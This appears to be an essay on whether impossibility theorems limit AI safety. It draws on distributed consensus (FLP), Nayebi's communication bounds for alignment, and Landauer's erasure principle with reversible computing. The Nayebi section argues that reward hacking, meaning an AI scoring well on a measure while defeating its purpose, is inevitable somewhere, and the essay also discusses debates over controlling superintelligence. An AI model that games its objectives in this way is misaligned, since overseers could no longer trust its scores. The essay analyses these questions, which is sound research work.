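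Other AI discoveries have mattered less in practice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The attacks did not affect systems in use. Later in the year, Anthropic published a quantum attack on two post-quantum standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that a panel of cryptographers called it "galactic" because it would take far more than 2^1000 operations. The panel still advised organisations to combine schemes built on different mathematics, so that one break could not defeat them all.

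People can still rely on typical-case hardness, but only as far as serious attacks have tested it, and AI has made those attacks stronger. A developer who says an AI's dangerous inputs are too rare for anyone to find needs a similar record of skilled people and machines trying to find them.

### The comparison with perpetual motion

Yampolskiy compares controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and *The Control Problem* suggests that long-term safe AGI may prove to be "the perpetual motion machine of our time". The forum commenter Noosphere89 rejected the comparison in an exchange preserved in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, arguing that no known obstacle blocks using safe, capable AI for alignment research the way thermodynamics blocks perpetual motion. There is far less evidence for the proposed obstacles than for the laws of thermodynamics, so they do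 not justify rejecting a plan without reading it.

Yudkowsky had not claimed otherwise. He had compared long, complicated alignment proposals to a machine that has become too complex for its inventor to see where it violates a conservation law. He replied that he was asking for the plan, not calling the goal physically impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, his best-known case for pessimism, he wrote that none of his argument was about impossibility in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

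Thermodynamics is such a strong obstacle to perpetual motion machines because an examiner can reject one without finding the faulty part. The conservation of energy applies to every design, and it follows from the premise that the laws of physics do not change over time, which physicists have tested extensively. A comparable obstacle to alignment would need a quantity that researchers could measure in any AI, however its developers trained it. It would also need a law governing that quantity, which engineers had tried hard and failed to break in many different systems, and a proof that a safe AI would break that law. The law would have to permit the safe narrow systems and kind people that already exist. *The Control Problem* calls for part of this, namely premises that are "empirically sound" and lead to a contradiction. Yao's premises, one of which is a forecast of what risks society will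 tolerate, fall far short of this standard.

Some pessimists instead compare the goals an AI might have to the arrangements of air molecules in a room. The air could in principle gather in one corner, but almost no arrangement leads there, and they argue that almost all possible goals would likewise be bad for people. Yao similarly argues that safe policies have "measure zero", so a random choice would practically never hit one. But nobody has a well-tested way of assigning probabilities to the goals that training produces, like the one physicists have for arrangements of molecules. Developers also do not choose policies at random, and measure zero does not make something hard to choose deliberately. Whole numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, and people write them down easily. The claim that failures are too rare to matter has the same weakness, since it also applies a probability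 from random sampling to a process that is not random.

Noosphere89's argument is a good reason not to dismiss every alignment plan in advance, but it does not include the working plan that Yudkowsky had asked for.

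## The view that a limit shows which requirement to give up

A third view is that an impossibility theorem is mainly useful as a guide to design. If no system can meet requirements A, B and C together, a designer can still ask for two of them, or for all three with one weakened. Lynch (1989) observed in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* that engineers usually keep working on a goal after someone proves it impossible. She did not think this was obstinate, because they have "some flexibility in their goals" and may settle for a method that works with high enough probability. The theorem's main effect may then be to make them state more exactly what their system achieves.

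### Agreement among computers that may crash

The best example comes from distributed computing, in which computers work together by exchanging messages. If a bank keeps its records on several machines, they must all record a transfer or all discard it. Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic method is sure to solve it if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash. In a deterministic method, a machine's next step depends only on its starting state and the messages it has received. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the proof settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

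Most of the premises make the engineer's task easier. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, at most one machine fails, and it fails simply by stopping. The proof requires only that some machine eventually decide. But the machines have no clocks, so they can't distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one.

The first step is to show that the system can start out undecided, meaning that it could still end with either 0 or 1 depending on the order in which messages arrive. Suppose three machines each begin with a vote of 0 or 1, and unanimous votes always win. Changing one vote at a time leads from 000 to 111 through 001 and 011. If the votes alone fixed the result, it would have to switch somewhere in this sequence, say between 001 and 011. Those two cases differ only in the second machine's vote. If that machine crashes before it sends anything, the other two have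 the same information in both cases and must reach the same result, which contradicts the switch. So at least one set of votes leaves the system undecided.

The second step is to show that the system can stay undecided. Suppose a message is waiting for machine P, and that delivering it always fixes the result, whatever happens first. Then at some point the result must depend on whether P receives the message now or just after one other event. If the other event happens at a different machine, the order makes no difference, because neither event affects the other. If it happens at P, suppose P stops responding. The other machines must decide without it, since it may have crashed. But P may only be slow, and when it resumes, the order of its two steps must still determine the result, even though the others have already chosen one. This is a contradiction, so some order of events delivers the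 message and leaves the system undecided.

Repeating the second step produces an endless run in which every message arrives and no machine crashes, but no machine ever reaches a decision. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow this, because the machines must always be able to continue if any one of them fails.

### What engineers gave up

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their theorem did not make the problem unsolvable in practice. They thought it showed a need for more realistic assumptions about timing and for less strict requirements, such as finishing only with probability 1, and engineers have since tried both.

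One way round the theorem is to let the machines toss coins. Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* describes the first such method, by Michael Ben-Or, which works as long as fewer than half the machines crash. In each round, every machine sends its vote to all the others and waits for as many votes as it can count on receiving. A machine that receives a majority for one value announces this to the others. If a machine receives enough of these announcements, it decides on that value. If it receives fewer, but at least one, it adopts the value as its next vote, and if it receives none, it tosses a coin to choose its next vote. The thresholds ensure that once any machine has decided, all the others adopt the same value.

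Endless runs are still possible, but they require an infinite series of unlucky tosses, so their total probability is zero. The expected time can be long, though later methods are faster. In the worst case, the machines may have to wait until all their coins match, which happens one time in 16 with five fair coins but only about once in 560 trillion with fifty.

Another way is to assume something about timing. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer studied networks in which delays have an unknown limit, or a known limit that applies only after some unknown moment. Either assumption makes consensus possible.

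Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, instead gave each machine a "failure detector", which supplies a list of machines that may have crashed. The list can be wrong for a long time. The machines can still reach agreement if most of them keep working, every crashed machine eventually stays on the list, and at least one working machine eventually stays off it. Harvard's course notes *Failure detectors* explain that real detectors use timeouts, listing a machine as a suspect when it has been silent for too long. Wrong suspicions waste time but cannot produce two different decisions, because each decision needs a majority and any two majorities share a member. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024) points out that detectors are harder to use when faulty machines can also send false messages.

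Working systems use these ideas. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, a 2006 Google paper, explains that Chubby relies on Paxos, a method that keeps machines consistent without any assumption about timing and needs clocks only to make progress. In Raft, a widely used alternative, machines expect regular signals from a leader. Codemia's *Raft Consensus* (2026) says that a machine typically calls an election after 150 to 300 milliseconds without a signal, and that the exact wait is random so that machines seldom run for leader at the same time.

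In both designs, engineers kept agreement and gave up the guarantee of always reaching it. Aspnes explains why designers of randomised methods make the same choice. Any disagreement between two machines occurs after finitely many coin tosses, so every possible disagreement has a probability above zero, and only the failure to finish can have a probability of exactly zero.

The drawback is that the system can occasionally stall. Lianza and Snook (2020), in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, describe a Cloudflare incident that disrupted the company's customer dashboard and programming interface for 6 hours and 33 minutes. A network switch had partly failed, and a group of machines could not elect a stable leader.

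Lynch's survey also shows that it can be hard to tell which requirements a theorem depends on. She and two colleagues had proved that certain protocols could not deliver messages reliably over a faulty channel. The proof assumed a limit on how many packets each message needs when all goes well, which looked like a technicality. Another group then found a protocol that works without the limit, although it gets slower with every message. Lynch was trying to prove such a protocol impossible when she heard about it. She estimated that about half her guesses about what would turn out to be impossible had been wrong.

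### Nayebi's version for alignment

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, applies the same approach to AI. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives such as honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, exchange messages and update their beliefs. They succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

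His most general result is that for some objectives and beliefs, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational, cooperative and able to compute anything instantly.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives a proof in which each agent holds a private number and the score depends on the sum. Two agents need about log(1/ε) bits to bring their estimates within ε of each other, since each bit halves the uncertainty. The proof then adds up these bits over every pair of the N agents and every one of the M objectives. Adding up the pairs overcounts, because one message can serve many pairs. In this example, all the agents could send their rounded numbers to a coordinator who sends back the sum, and the communication needed would grow roughly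 with N instead of N². This shortcut does not remove the factor M, which matters more for Nayebi's conclusions.

Two further bounds grow with the number of states. The first replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. It applies when each bit can shift the agents' odds by only a limited factor and they reconcile those beliefs in a particular way before discussing the objective. The second concerns agents with limited computing power who learn by sampling. They may need about 1/ν samples, and Nayebi constructs a case in which ν is about e^−D, so the number of samples grows exponentially with D.

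He also gives a method by which rational agents always succeed, so he does not call alignment impossible. He says the theorem "simply forces wise menu choices", and he advises choosing a small set of objectives on which people can agree. He has proposed such a set for corrigibility. He also argues that finite testing will always miss some rare, harmful states, and that "reward hacking" (scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose) is therefore inevitable somewhere. He recommends that testers concentrate on the states that matter most for safety instead of trying to cover everything evenly.

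### Are the numbers large enough?

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable". Whether that follows depends on the size of the bound. With a million objectives, three agents and ε = 0.01, the general bound is about 6 × 10^7 bits, or 7.5 megabytes, if we ignore the unknown constant. Even if people had to supply every bit as a yes-or-no judgement, 40 people could finish in about a year by making one judgement every five seconds for eight hours a day. For the five objectives in Nayebi's diagram of current training methods, the bound is about 300 bits.

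The bound becomes prohibitive only if M, the number of objectives, is exponentially large, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every state. A hundred yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in about 10^30 ways, and no conversation could cover that many objectives. But people teach children and new colleagues what they value with far fewer lessons, which suggests that human values have a structure that doesn't require a separate objective for each situation. An AI might need more lessons than a child, because a child already shares much of human nature with the teacher.

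The claim that D is enormous is more plausible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 words. However, the bound that contains D applies only to one class of methods, and it also depends on ν, which is zero when two agents start with the same beliefs. Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that the number of messages such agents need does not depend on D. That number is on the order of 1/(δε²), or a million when the tolerances δ and ε are both 0.01.

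In an earlier version, Nayebi suggests that AI models trained mostly on human writing may start with beliefs close to ours. Being close may not be enough, since a ν of one in a million still leaves Dν at 10^24 when D is 10^30. Grouping the states would help more. A rule against revealing a password, for example, needs only two groups: outputs that reveal it and outputs that don't. Nobody knows how far human values allow this kind of grouping, and we can't find out from the theorem.

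The exponential bound on sampling depends on an extremely rare event. With only 100 states, its probability is e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so an event that unlikely can hardly change an average, and two agents who disagree only about it start out agreeing to within any practical ε. The event matters if someone can bring it about deliberately, or if an objective measures rare disasters separately, which Nayebi says his model allows.

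He calculates that two agents with limited computing power could need about 10 to the power of 19 trillion operations to reach even loose agreement. This figure, his most startling, is an upper bound for one particular method, not a lower bound for all methods, and a better method might need far less. The earlier version put the figure for the same tolerances at 10 to the power of 26 billion, but that calculation assumed only one possible state, which leaves the agents nothing to disagree about.

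Nayebi calls his model a best case, because real agents are less rational and may not cooperate. The agents are a best case, but the bounds are for the hardest objectives and beliefs that fit the model, and real ones may be easier. Agreement is also less than most people want from alignment, since an AI could predict exactly how its users would score an action and still do something they would hate.

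### When nothing can be spared

The main objection to this view is that it assumes a designer can safely give up one of the requirements. In a database, a delay usually does less harm than two contradictory records, so engineers know which failure to accept. Yampolskiy, who sees no value in partial safety, would deny that advanced AI offers such a choice. If every requirement is essential, the theorem is a reason not to build the system. The same question arises in certifying AI systems, which some researchers describe as a trilemma.

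Nayebi's advice has a drawback, because some people may care most about an objective that lacks general agreement. This is often tolerable for a narrow product such as a coding assistant, which can be useful without addressing moral disputes. Those disputes are harder to leave out of a system that advises governments or acts on its own across many parts of life.

The theorem also doesn't determine who chooses which requirement to give up. Cloudflare's engineers chose the design, but its failure also harmed the company's customers. An AI developer under pressure from competitors may find it easier to relax a safety requirement than to accept a slower or less capable product, even if the public would choose differently.

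## Energy and computation: from a cost on every step to a cost on erasure

In the 1950s many physicists and engineers believed that every step of a computation must release a minimum amount of heat. They had respectable reasons but were wrong. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found the limit that replaced theirs, which applies only to erasing information, but he drew a false conclusion from it. The important mistakes were in premises and in claims about what a calculation covered, not in algebra, so a proof checker would have been little help.

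### A demon and a one-molecule engine

The second law of thermodynamics rules out a machine that keeps turning heat into work when everything around it is at the same temperature. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that could get around this law by guarding a door between two boxes of gas, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One box heats up, the other cools down, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. Physicists call this being Maxwell's demon, and it seems to need only information about the molecules.

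In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box. His engine repeats four steps:

1. Slide a partition into the middle of the box.
2. Find out which half the molecule is in.
3. Attach a weight so that the molecule lifts it by pushing the partition into the empty half.
4. Remove the partition and start again.

One molecule in a volume v at absolute temperature T exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. As its space doubles from V/2 to V, it does work equal to

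∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2

which at room temperature is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The energy comes from the heat of the walls. If nothing else in the cycle cost anything, the engine would break the second law, so some part of the cycle must cost at least as much as the engine gains.

Szilard did not make clear which step of the cycle increases entropy. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer’s principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell’s Demon*, calls Szilard's paper "tantalizingly ambiguous". Most of the text seems to attribute the entropy increase to finding the molecule, but the mathematics places it later, when the apparatus resets for the next cycle. Later physicists mostly followed the text.

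### A charge on every step

The belief about computers came from a quick argument. A computer must store each bit in a physical part, and heat jostles that part with an energy of about kT. A signal needs at least that much energy to stand out from the jostling, so each logic step seemed to use about kT.

The signal needs the energy, but the step doesn't necessarily use it up. A pendulum carries energy through every swing and loses very little of it. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, a 1994 retrospective, Landauer recalls that people at the blackboard found an energy they could "associate with" a step, then assumed the step must turn that energy into heat.

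Physicists thought that measurement dissipates about kT ln 2 of energy per bit, and that sending a bit down a line dissipates the same amount. A computer appears to do both constantly, since its parts respond to each other's states and pass signals on. These two beliefs made it easier to conclude that every step of a computation must dissipate energy.

Landauer doubted that the record supports the usual attribution of the bound to John von Neumann and Léon Brillouin. The wording attributed to von Neumann, a minimum of kT ln 2 "per elementary act of information", comes from Arthur Burks, who published it in 1966, nine years after von Neumann's death. Landauer thought von Neumann could have answered the question properly and perhaps had, but nobody had published evidence of it. Brillouin's 1956 book has a chapter on computing that never discusses a logical operation such as AND. Bennett, who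 worked with Landauer at IBM, was less cautious and listed both men among the "giants" who held the mistaken belief.

According to Landauer, most of the discussion in the 1950s was casual and unpublished. That may help explain why the belief lasted, since critics had no careful proof to examine.

### The price of one way to look

Brillouin and Dennis Gabor made the argument about measurement. They reasoned that to find a molecule in a warm box, the demon has to bounce a photon off it. The box already glows with thermal radiation, so the photon must have an energy well above kT to stand out. The demon loses that energy when it detects the photon, and the loss exceeds the work gained, so the second law holds.

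This correctly calculates the energy needed for one way of finding a molecule, but it gives no reason to think that every other way needs as much. Landauer (1991), in *Information Is Physical*, says that Brillouin, Gabor and many later authors did not ask how they knew their method was the least wasteful. A lower bound has to cover every possible method, as the counting proof about compression covers every possible compressor.

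Landauer also described a way to acquire a bit that uses less energy. A particle rests in a bowl, with heavy friction. An operator slowly flattens the bottom of the bowl, then raises a ridge that divides it into two hollows. While the bottom is flat, a slight push from a second particle, already settled in the left or right hollow of a neighbouring bowl, determines which hollow the first particle will end up in. When the operation ends, the first particle's position is a copy of the second's.

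Heat comes only from friction as the particle moves, and slower motion produces less heat. The operator can therefore make the heat from the copy as small as he likes by taking longer. The copy is also a measurement, because the first bowl now holds information about its neighbour, and it can release less than kT ln 2 of heat.

The demon still fails because its memory, which now records "left" or "right", must be erased before the next cycle. Bennett (1982) identified this erasure, not the measurement, as the step that preserves the second law.

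Bennett later showed that no argument about photons is needed to explain why even Gabor's light-based engine fails. When a molecule wanders into one end of a long cylinder, a trap closes behind it and dissipates an energy E. The molecule then expands to fill the cylinder, which is X times as long as the trapped section, and does work equal to kT ln X. This work exceeds E if X is large enough, but a trap that dissipates E when it closes can also spring open by chance, with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). Suppose X is 1,000 and E is 5 kT, so the work is 6.9 kT. The molecule is in the right place about one time in 1,000, but the trap reopens about one time in 148, so the engine runs backwards. If E is above 6.9 kT, the engine runs forwards but dissipates more energy than it produces as work. Brillouin and Gabor were right that the demon cannot violate the second law, which probably made their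 explanation look sounder than it was.

### Shannon's formula outside its channel

Claude Shannon's work on communication suffered a similar misreading. Besides his theorem on compression, he found the greatest rate at which a certain kind of line can carry information without error. If the line has bandwidth W, the signal has power P and the noise has power N, the rate in bits per second is

C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

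Thermal noise has power N = kTW. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the line carries W bits a second using a power of kTW, so each bit takes kT of energy. A weaker signal carries fewer bits a second but uses less energy for each. As the signal power approaches zero, the energy per bit falls towards kT ln 2 but never goes below it.

The calculation is correct for a linear line, where noise adds to the signal, if the receiver turns the message's energy into heat. Later authors applied the result to all communication, which Landauer says Shannon never did. But people also send information in other ways, such as by posting a letter or a floppy disk. A row of the reshaped bowls could also carry a message, with each particle copying the one before. A little noise does not knock a particle out of its hollow, and the heat per bit falls as the row runs more slowly.

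Landauer had published counterexamples by 1987. In 1994 he complained that the field had mostly ignored them and that only one critic, Wolfgang Porod, had paid him "the compliment of a debate". Shannon's theorem remained true, but the bridge claim that a linear transmission line represents every way of moving a bit was mistaken.

### Landauer's argument about erasure

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Landauer asked which operations must produce heat. He imagined a particle in one of two hollows, labelled ZERO and ONE, and an operation called RESTORE TO ONE that leaves the particle in ONE wherever it started.

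If the operator knows where the particle is, the operation need not use up any energy. A particle in ONE can stay there. A particle in ZERO needs a push over the ridge, but the operator can recover the energy of the push by slowing the particle on its way down. These are two different procedures, though, and a computer normally applies the same one regardless of the data.

Without friction, no single sequence of pushes can bring the particle to rest in ONE from both possible starting states, ZERO and ONE. The laws of mechanics allow any frictionless motion to run in reverse. If such a sequence existed, the reversed pushes would have to take a particle at rest in ONE to ZERO in one case and leave it in ONE in the other. But the starting state is the same in both cases, and mechanics allows only one outcome from it. Restoring the bit to ONE therefore takes friction, which produces heat.

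Landauer counted states to calculate the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. Entropy is k ln Ω, where Ω is the number of microscopic states a system can be in. A bit that may be ZERO or ONE has twice as many possible states as a bit that is certainly ONE, so resetting it to ONE halves Ω and lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. The philosopher John Norton disputes that reasoning of this kind proves the bound. Physicists have measured the heat from erasing single bits.

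Landauer claimed less than people often attribute to him. He said his reasoning gave "no guarantee that this minimum is in fact achievable". He also applied the full minimum energy loss only to bits that are equally likely to be ZERO or ONE. Restoring a string of bits already known to be ONE requires no energy, because the operator can leave it alone.

The same counting gives the minimum heat for other operations that discard information. In Landauer's example, a machine holds three bits, p, q and r. In one step it replaces both p and q with the old r, and replaces r with "p AND q". Eight equally likely starting states become four final states, two with probability 3/8 and two with probability 1/8. The entropy falls from 3 bits to about 1.81, a loss of 1.19 bits. Landauer gave the minimum heat as 1.18 kT, but he seems to have mixed up his units. Each lost bit releases at least kT ln 2 of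 heat, so the correct figure is about 0.82 kT, though the difference does not affect his argument.

Bennett later noted that the entropy does not have to leave as heat, since a machine could instead increase the disorder of something else in its surroundings. He also noted that erasing a random bit wastes nothing overall, because the surroundings gain exactly the entropy that the data lose. Waste comes from applying a general-purpose erasure to data whose value was already fixed, as it usually is inside a computer.

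### The conclusion Landauer got wrong

Landauer then argued that a useful computer must discard information. If so, every useful computer would have to expend the minimum energy he said erasure requires, and a slightly weaker version of the old belief would have been true.

He began with the machines of his day, which constantly discarded information. An AND gate has two inputs and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three possible inputs. He then considered reversible machines in which each new bit depends on at most two old ones. He showed that every gate in such a machine must output 0 and 1 equally often. Only four kinds of gate do this: copying an input, inverting it, outputting 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and outputting 1 when the two inputs match. No combination of them makes an AND gate.

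But Landauer also described a three-bit gate, now called the Toffoli gate, that solves this problem. It leaves p and q unchanged and flips r if p and q are both 1. If r starts at 0, it ends as "p AND q". Using the gate a second time restores the original r, so no information disappears.

Once he had the right gate, Landauer gave a different reason for pessimism. Every AND needs a fresh 0 to write on, so a program with a billion such steps needs about a billion extra bits to hold the intermediate results. Before the machine can run another program, somebody has to set those bits back to 0, which is the erasure the machine was supposed to avoid. Landauer concluded that the reversible machine only moves the energy loss from running a program to loading one. It would also need a designer who knew in advance how many steps each program would take, which made it little better than a printed table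 of answers.

In his argument, the machine can only keep an intermediate result or erase it. A third option requires only the gate he had already described.

### Compute, copy, run backwards

In *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Bennett (1973) proved that a general-purpose computer can be reversible at every step. The machine computes the answer while recording its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backwards until the record is blank again.

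A small circuit shows how this works. It checks whether three input bits, a, b and c, are all 1. It has two scratch bits, s and t, and an answer bit, z, which all start at 0. The table tracks their values when a, b and c are all 1.

| Step | Operation | s | t | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Flip s if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Flip t if s and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
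| 3 | Flip z if t is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Flip t if s and c are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Flip s if a and b are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Steps 1 and 2 compute the answer, step 3 copies it, and steps 4 and 5 undo the computation. Each step is its own inverse, so no information is lost. Both scratch bits finish at 0 whatever the inputs, so they can be reused. Without the copy, steps 4 and 5 would leave no record of the answer.

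Landauer's bound sets a minimum heat release for clearing bits, but the machine can clear s and t without releasing that heat. Bennett pointed out that s and t are not random, because the machine still holds what it needs to reconstruct them. For example, s is always "a AND b", and the machine still has a and b. A device that cleared s and t without consulting the inputs would be treating them as unknown, and if the inputs were random, it would have to release at least 1.06 kT ln 2 of heat on average.

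The machine ends up with the input and the answer. If the user no longer wants the input, erasing it need dissipate at most kT ln 2 of energy per bit, however long the computation was. For a program that takes 1,000 bits of input and would otherwise discard a bit at each of a billion steps, the minimum falls from up to a billion times kT ln 2 to at most 1,000 times kT ln 2.

Reversible logic makes this saving possible but doesn't provide the hardware. Bennett and others described model computers in which thermal motion jostles the parts back and forth between logical states, while a weak force keeps the computation drifting forwards. A weaker force makes the machine slower but reduces the heat released per step, with no minimum above zero. Some critics, including Porod, rejected this in print in 1984. Bennett thought that explicit models had largely answered them, and he cited the copying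 of DNA into RNA as a natural process that runs almost reversibly. Landauer noted that a machine which detects and corrects errors has to discard them, so at any speed it dissipates energy in proportion to how often they happen.

When Bennett explained the idea to him in 1971, Landauer by his own account neither believed nor understood it at first, and took some months to accept it. He gave up the premise that useful computers have to erase information, but his bound on erasure was unaffected.

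### Time against memory

According to Bennett's lecture slides, his method turns a computation of n steps into 2n reversible steps and needs extra memory proportional to n. He compares the record to a row of stepping stones that someone lays across a river and then picks up again. For a long program, the extra memory is a worse problem than the doubled time.

In 1989 he showed how to save most of the memory by taking more time. The method divides the computation into equal stretches. A stone can represent a saved copy of the machine's state at the end of a stretch. The machine can put down or pick up a stone only if there is one on the previous spot, because it needs the earlier state to compute or undo the later one. To cross a long distance with few stones, it leaves a stone at the halfway point, continues to the far side, and then goes back over the first half to remove the halfway stone.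 It crosses each half in the same way, by dividing it again.

Doubling the distance therefore triples the work but needs only one more stone. To cross 1,024 stretches, the simple method makes 2,047 moves with 1,024 stones, while the dividing method makes 59,049 moves with at most 11. Cutting each stretch into more than two parts reduces the extra time. In general, Bennett found that the time can grow as n^(1+ε), with ε as small as the designer likes, while the memory exceeds the original program's by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of n. That factor gets bigger as ε gets smaller.

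In principle, a designer can therefore avoid erasure and calculate the overhead in advance. Landauer was right that saving everything would be impractical, but he mistakenly treated the most obvious way of saving it as the only way.

### Landauer looks back

In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer wrote of the field's early estimates, "All of the first answers have been misleading." He thought that earlier successes had encouraged the researchers who made them. The study of steam engines had produced limits that hold for engines of any design, and Shannon had done something similar for communication. It seemed natural that computers would also have such a limit, and that a short calculation would find it.

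Landauer included his own errors. For years, the only designs for reversible computers were impractical mechanical devices or chains of chemical reactions, and he looked for a deep reason why no electrical version existed. Then Konstantin Likharev designed one with superconducting circuits, and Landauer wrote, "There was no deep mystery!" He had also assumed that ordinary AND and OR gates were useless in a reversible machine because their inputs can't always be recovered from their outputs. In circuits that engineers proposed in 1992, the ordinary gates work because the input signal stays in place until the output has been undone.

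Landauer blamed the slow progress partly on a lack of experiments and partly on researchers who entered the field without reading others' work. Ultimately, he thought the problem was just hard for people of our ability. He warned that a participant's memories are not a disciplined history. His account also favours him in one respect, since it ends with his own principle intact. But most of the errors he describes are visible in the published arguments, and he had no obvious motive to invent mistakes of his own.

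He looked for a deep reason why nobody had built an electrical reversible computer, but few of the people interested in the subject knew how to design circuits. His search is a warning to anyone who infers a limit on AI from a run of failures. We need to know who tried and how hard before we treat such failures as strong evidence.

### Chips that recover their charge

An ordinary chip represents a 1 by charging a small capacitance C to a voltage V. Each switching event turns ½CV² into heat, however slowly the input arrives. An "adiabatic" circuit raises the voltage gradually instead, so that little energy goes to waste in the wires, and then draws the charge back into the power supply. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the approximate loss in each cycle as

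(RC/τ)CV² + a fixed residue + (leakage power × τ)

where R is the resistance of the path and τ is the time the voltage takes to rise. If τ is 100 times RC, the first term is a fiftieth of the ordinary loss. Slowing down further reduces that term but gives the transistors more time to leak, so each circuit has a best speed. The residue depends on the design. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) traced it to three causes in simulations of one family of circuits, including a needless recharging of the output that nobody had reported before.

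Erasure matters in these adiabatic circuits even though they operate far above Landauer's limit. A circuit can recover its charge only along a conducting path, and that path exists only if the circuit undoes the logic. When it discards a bit, it loses the whole charge. According to Thornton, switching in ordinary chips uses roughly a million times Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2, so each discarded bit wastes about that much energy. Reversible logic is therefore useful long before circuits approach the minimum.

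Engineers have been trying to exploit this for decades. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen programmes have made adiabatic test chips. Many worked as expected, but none became a commercial product. After each attempt, people argued that reversible logic faces fundamental limits, such as leakage, extra area and lower speed. The next funders then accepted those limits as risks and paid for another test chip. DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle was instead that the coil storing the returned energy wastes too much of it. He is proposing a better coil, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but he notes that others had identified the problem by 1993. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* adds that ordinary chips were improving so fast around 2000 that industry saw no need for an alternative.

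The London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News, in *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, reported that it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank, who worked on reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s and is now at Vaire, said Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip energy-recycling power supply.

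Vaire measures its progress by a recovery factor, the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy that turns into heat. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* explains that a chip with a factor of R recovers a fraction 1 − 1/R of the energy its logic uses. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1 and recovers nothing. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a factor of 1.41 for Ice River's adder, which means it recovers 29 per cent, and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors, which recovers 44 per cent. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the logic was deliberately simple because the company had put most of its effort into the power supply.

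Ice River can't settle whether the minimum of kT ln 2 applies to every step, as in the old bound, or only to erasure, as in Landauer's. If an ordinary chip uses a million times kT ln 2 for each switching event, a chip that saves 30 per cent still uses about 700,000 times kT ln 2, which is far above the minimum under either bound. The case against the old bound rests on Bennett's construction and the models that go with it. The chip does show that the ½CV² lost in ordinary switching comes from the design rather than a law of nature, and that a working circuit can recover part of it.

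It is also some way from a product. An engineer outside the company told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow and will take a long time to become mainstream. DeBenedictis said Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead. The slowness matters less for work that many chips can share, as in much of AI. In the ideal case, a chip at half speed uses half the energy per operation and does half as many operations per second, so it draws a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the original work for half the power. Earley made essentially this argument to FirstPrinciples. However, the buyer has to pay for twice as many chips, and leakage limits how much energy can be saved by running them more slowly.

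More recent proposals suggest that reversible chips may first be useful where removing heat is especially expensive. DeBenedictis calculates that one layer of superconducting coils could power a reversible version of an existing chip that controls quantum computers at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. A leading AI processor would need hundreds of layers.

Cold also makes it easy to misjudge how close a device is to the limit. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that switches at −269 °C using an estimated five times the minimum energy. That minimum is proportional to absolute temperature, so it is about a seventieth of its room-temperature value. But a refrigerator has to pump out the heat. Even a perfect one would raise the total energy about seventyfold, to five times the room-temperature minimum, and real refrigerators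 need much more.

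## Whether the erasure bound is proved, and what the experiments showed

Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, that erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued since the 1990s that nobody has proved it. His critics answered with better proofs, and experimenters measured the heat from single erasures. Neither ended the dispute, because Norton questions the proofs' premises and no experiment can test every possible way of erasing a bit.

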